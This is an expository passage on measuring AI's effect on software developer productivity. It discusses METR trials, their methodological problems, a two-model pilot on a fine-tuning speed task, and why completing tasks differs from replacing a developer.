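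Leaving out even a few tasks of that kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 44, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no effect.

The recorded times also became less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to report how long each task had taken. If a developer runs two tasks side by side for two hours and records two hours for each, the recorded total is four hours when only two have passed. Some developers also reported that code quality or the amount of testing and documentation changed when they used AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

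Because of these problems, the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one, but METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" about its size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The measured times support that claim less well than the interviews and the developers' refusal to work without AI. But developers may refuse because working with AI is less tiring rather than faster, and METR's earlier trial showed that developers' own estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable.

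METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same task: speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times.

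This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Participants couldn't choose a convenient task, nobody had to work without AI, and the pilot counted only active human time, which excludes the hours spent waiting for an agent. But the pilot doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Multiplying the 1.8 by a speedup from the earlier trial would be a mistake, since the tasks, the participants and the way of counting time all differed.

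The task is also close to ideal for an agent. It has one goal, making the script faster, and anyone can measure progress by timing it. A developer with the shop's two-address problem would probably gain less from a better model, at least until they had settled on a plan. If the ratio held for a whole month, a project that takes 160 hours of active work with Opus 4.6 would take about 89 with Fable 5. That would be a large gain from one change of model, but a person would still have to work for more than two weeks.

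### Replacing tasks and replacing a developer

Completing a month's worth of tasks is different from replacing a developer for a month. A company with a list of 160 well-described repairs may care only that they get done. But it also employs a developer to work out which repairs are worth making, explain to a colleague why a feature will be late, and remember next year why the program stores one purchase as two orders. METR likewise denies that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people.

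Counting completed tasks can therefore exaggerate what an agent contributes. In a May 2026 survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about how long tasks take (speed) and what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable" (value). The two can differ because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster to do. A developer with an agent might spend a week building five internal tools that would once have taken a month. If nobody would have paid for a month of work on those tools, the agent has added much less than a month's worth of value.

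Yet agents could reduce the number of developers a company needs without being able to do any one developer's whole job. If agents did 100 hours of a developer's 160-hour month, and instructing them and checking their work took 20, the developer would need 80 hours for what used to take 160. Five people could then do the work of ten. Those five would still plan, answer questions and take responsibility for the code. Whether the company keeps the other five depends on how much more software it wants, which tests of agents cannot measure.
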